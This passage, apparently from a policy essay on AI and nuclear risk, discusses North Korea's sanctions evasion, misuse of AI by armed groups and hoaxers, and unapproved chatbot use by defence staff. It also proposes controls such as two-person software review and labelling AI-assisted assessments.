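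Sanctions hinder North Korea but don't stop it. According to Sokolin's *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* (2026), investigators found many counterfeit American and European parts in North Korean missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine, which suggests that the originals are hard to get. North Korea still built the missiles. A 2016 Security Council resolution prohibits scientific cooperation with the country, yet 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found North Korean researchers still working on AI with people at foreign universities, including in the United States and South Korea.

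North Korea might not need to import chips either. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* describes how the country could rent computing through shell companies, although the think tank whose study it covers did not accuse any provider of having such a customer. North Korea could afford the rent, since its hackers stole a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The UN experts who used to monitor the sanctions lost their mandate in 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal.

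The United States and South Korea may have more influence over Kim's motive. If he thinks they would try to kill him in the first hour of a war, every exercise gives him a reason to prepare retaliation that doesn't depend on him. The two countries could stop rehearsing attacks on the leadership, or give notice of exercises so that North Korea doesn't mistake one for an attack. But South Korea plans these strikes partly to deter Kim from using nuclear weapons, and he might not believe a promise to abandon the plans. Giving notice is easier, but it requires Kim's government to listen, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks North Korea is unlikely to reopen communications with South Korea's current government.

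### Armed groups and criminals

In October 2026, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) took up AI and armed groups. One of the three subjects of its new forum on military AI is such groups' misuse of AI for "operational planning, execution, and logistics", according to WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026). Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* reports that UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said armed groups already use AI for these purposes.

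The published descriptions of this work don't mention attacks on nuclear command. Geiss warned at the same press conference that the room for human judgment was shrinking in the nuclear domain, but he was speaking about military AI in general. The forum can't bind anyone. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty help fund the centre that runs it, and Pakistan is a partner in the launch, according to Arab48, a news site. UNIDIR therefore still has a chance to raise the risk of such attacks with governments that have nuclear command systems to protect.

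Conventional weapons provide better evidence of what AI adds for armed groups. Researchers counted 440 cases of non-state actors using armed drones between 2016 and 2020, according to Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, and drug cartels have since adopted drones with AI. An armed drone can hurt people at a nuclear base, but it doesn't give its owner a way to send a launch order. A group that wanted to cause a nuclear strike would more realistically try to convince a nuclear-armed government that it was under attack.

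A hoax caller has already alarmed a nuclear-armed state without using AI. In November 2008, while gunmen were attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day, though it is not known to have readied nuclear weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant then in a Pakistani prison. Today, such a caller could use AI to imitate the minister's voice.

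A state's own AI could make the state easier to deceive. Software that searches public posts and videos for signs of war might count fifty copies of one forged video as fifty separate reports. A person can make the same mistake, but software can repeat it across thousands of posts before anyone checks.

Breaking into a launch system is much harder than fooling someone who advises a leader. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The US Energy Department said very few systems were affected, and access to an agency's office network is far short of access to a launch system. Microsoft attributed attacks using the flaw partly to groups backed by the Chinese state, so the incident is better evidence of what states can do than of what criminals can do.

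States can agree to act against armed groups, which cannot sign treaties themselves. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep non-state actors from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A forged video is not one of these weapons. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* describes another UNIDIR project, which will assess how well existing non-proliferation rules work for AI.

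AI companies can watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but they can't see what someone does with a downloaded model. Chip controls are even less useful, since someone can forge a voice on an ordinary computer. Nuclear-armed states have better defences of their own. An official who receives a threat can call back on a known number, and a warning centre can require a second source that doesn't depend on the internet. A leader who doesn't plan to launch on warning has time to discover a hoax.

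### AI that nobody approved

Staff sometimes bring unapproved software into defence work because it is convenient. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Pentagon employees had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on their work computers for at least two days before the department began to block it. The report didn't connect them to nuclear weapons. The American intelligence report that wrongly flagged a Chinese ship in spring 2026 did concern parts for nuclear weapons, and an analyst had apparently used a chatbot. It isn't clear whether anyone had approved that use.

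People in nuclear jobs also take shortcuts. In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat found that American soldiers at bases in Europe had put details about nuclear weapons storage into public flashcard apps, apparently to memorise them. In 2014 the US Air Force implicated more than 90 missile officers at a base in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests, some of them by text message. Air Force investigators blamed pressure to get perfect scores. Neither case involved AI, but a chatbot would have been useful both for memorising the details and for cheating on the tests.

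None of these cases put AI into nuclear command. They are all American, and a government would probably keep a more serious case secret, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens. They do suggest that it would start with a tired analyst using AI to get a summary rather than with an engineer modifying launch equipment.

Such a summary could do more harm than it seems. Suppose two analysts each misread a satellite image 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one image in 400. But if both quietly ask the same chatbot and accept its answer, and it is wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong about one image in 20, while their superiors still think they have two independent opinions.

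A contractor could introduce AI on a larger scale, for instance in a routine update to software that a warning centre already uses. Customers don't always know how their suppliers work. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had engineers in China helping to maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American escorts who often lacked the skills to check their work. A former Pentagon chief information officer said he had not known about the arrangement. Microsoft ended it within days of the report.

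A treaty could make a government responsible for its staff and suppliers, but the government can't declare software it doesn't know about. Foreign inspectors would be even less likely to find it. Export controls don't apply to someone who already works inside the country and has a computer. Only the state can do much about this danger, and it has a strong reason to, because unapproved AI exposes it to the risks of automation without any testing.

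American rules already require two authorised people for work on nuclear weapons, so that nobody can tamper with a weapon alone. Nuclear forces could apply the same principle to software, with one person proposing a change and another testing it. They could also check computers against a list of every approved program and require suppliers to disclose any machine learning in an update. Disconnecting computers from the internet blocks public chatbots, but somebody can still bring in a downloaded model on a USB drive. In 2008, malicious software on such a drive got into classified American military networks.

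Punishment alone could make unapproved AI use harder to detect, because analysts who fear for their careers will hide it. It would help to give them approved tools for harmless work and to require a label on any assessment that AI helped write. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a site that offers its staff approved chatbots. This should reduce the temptation to use unapproved ones, but it also makes AI a normal part of the work. An analyst who uses it all day for unclassified reports may want it most during a nuclear alert.
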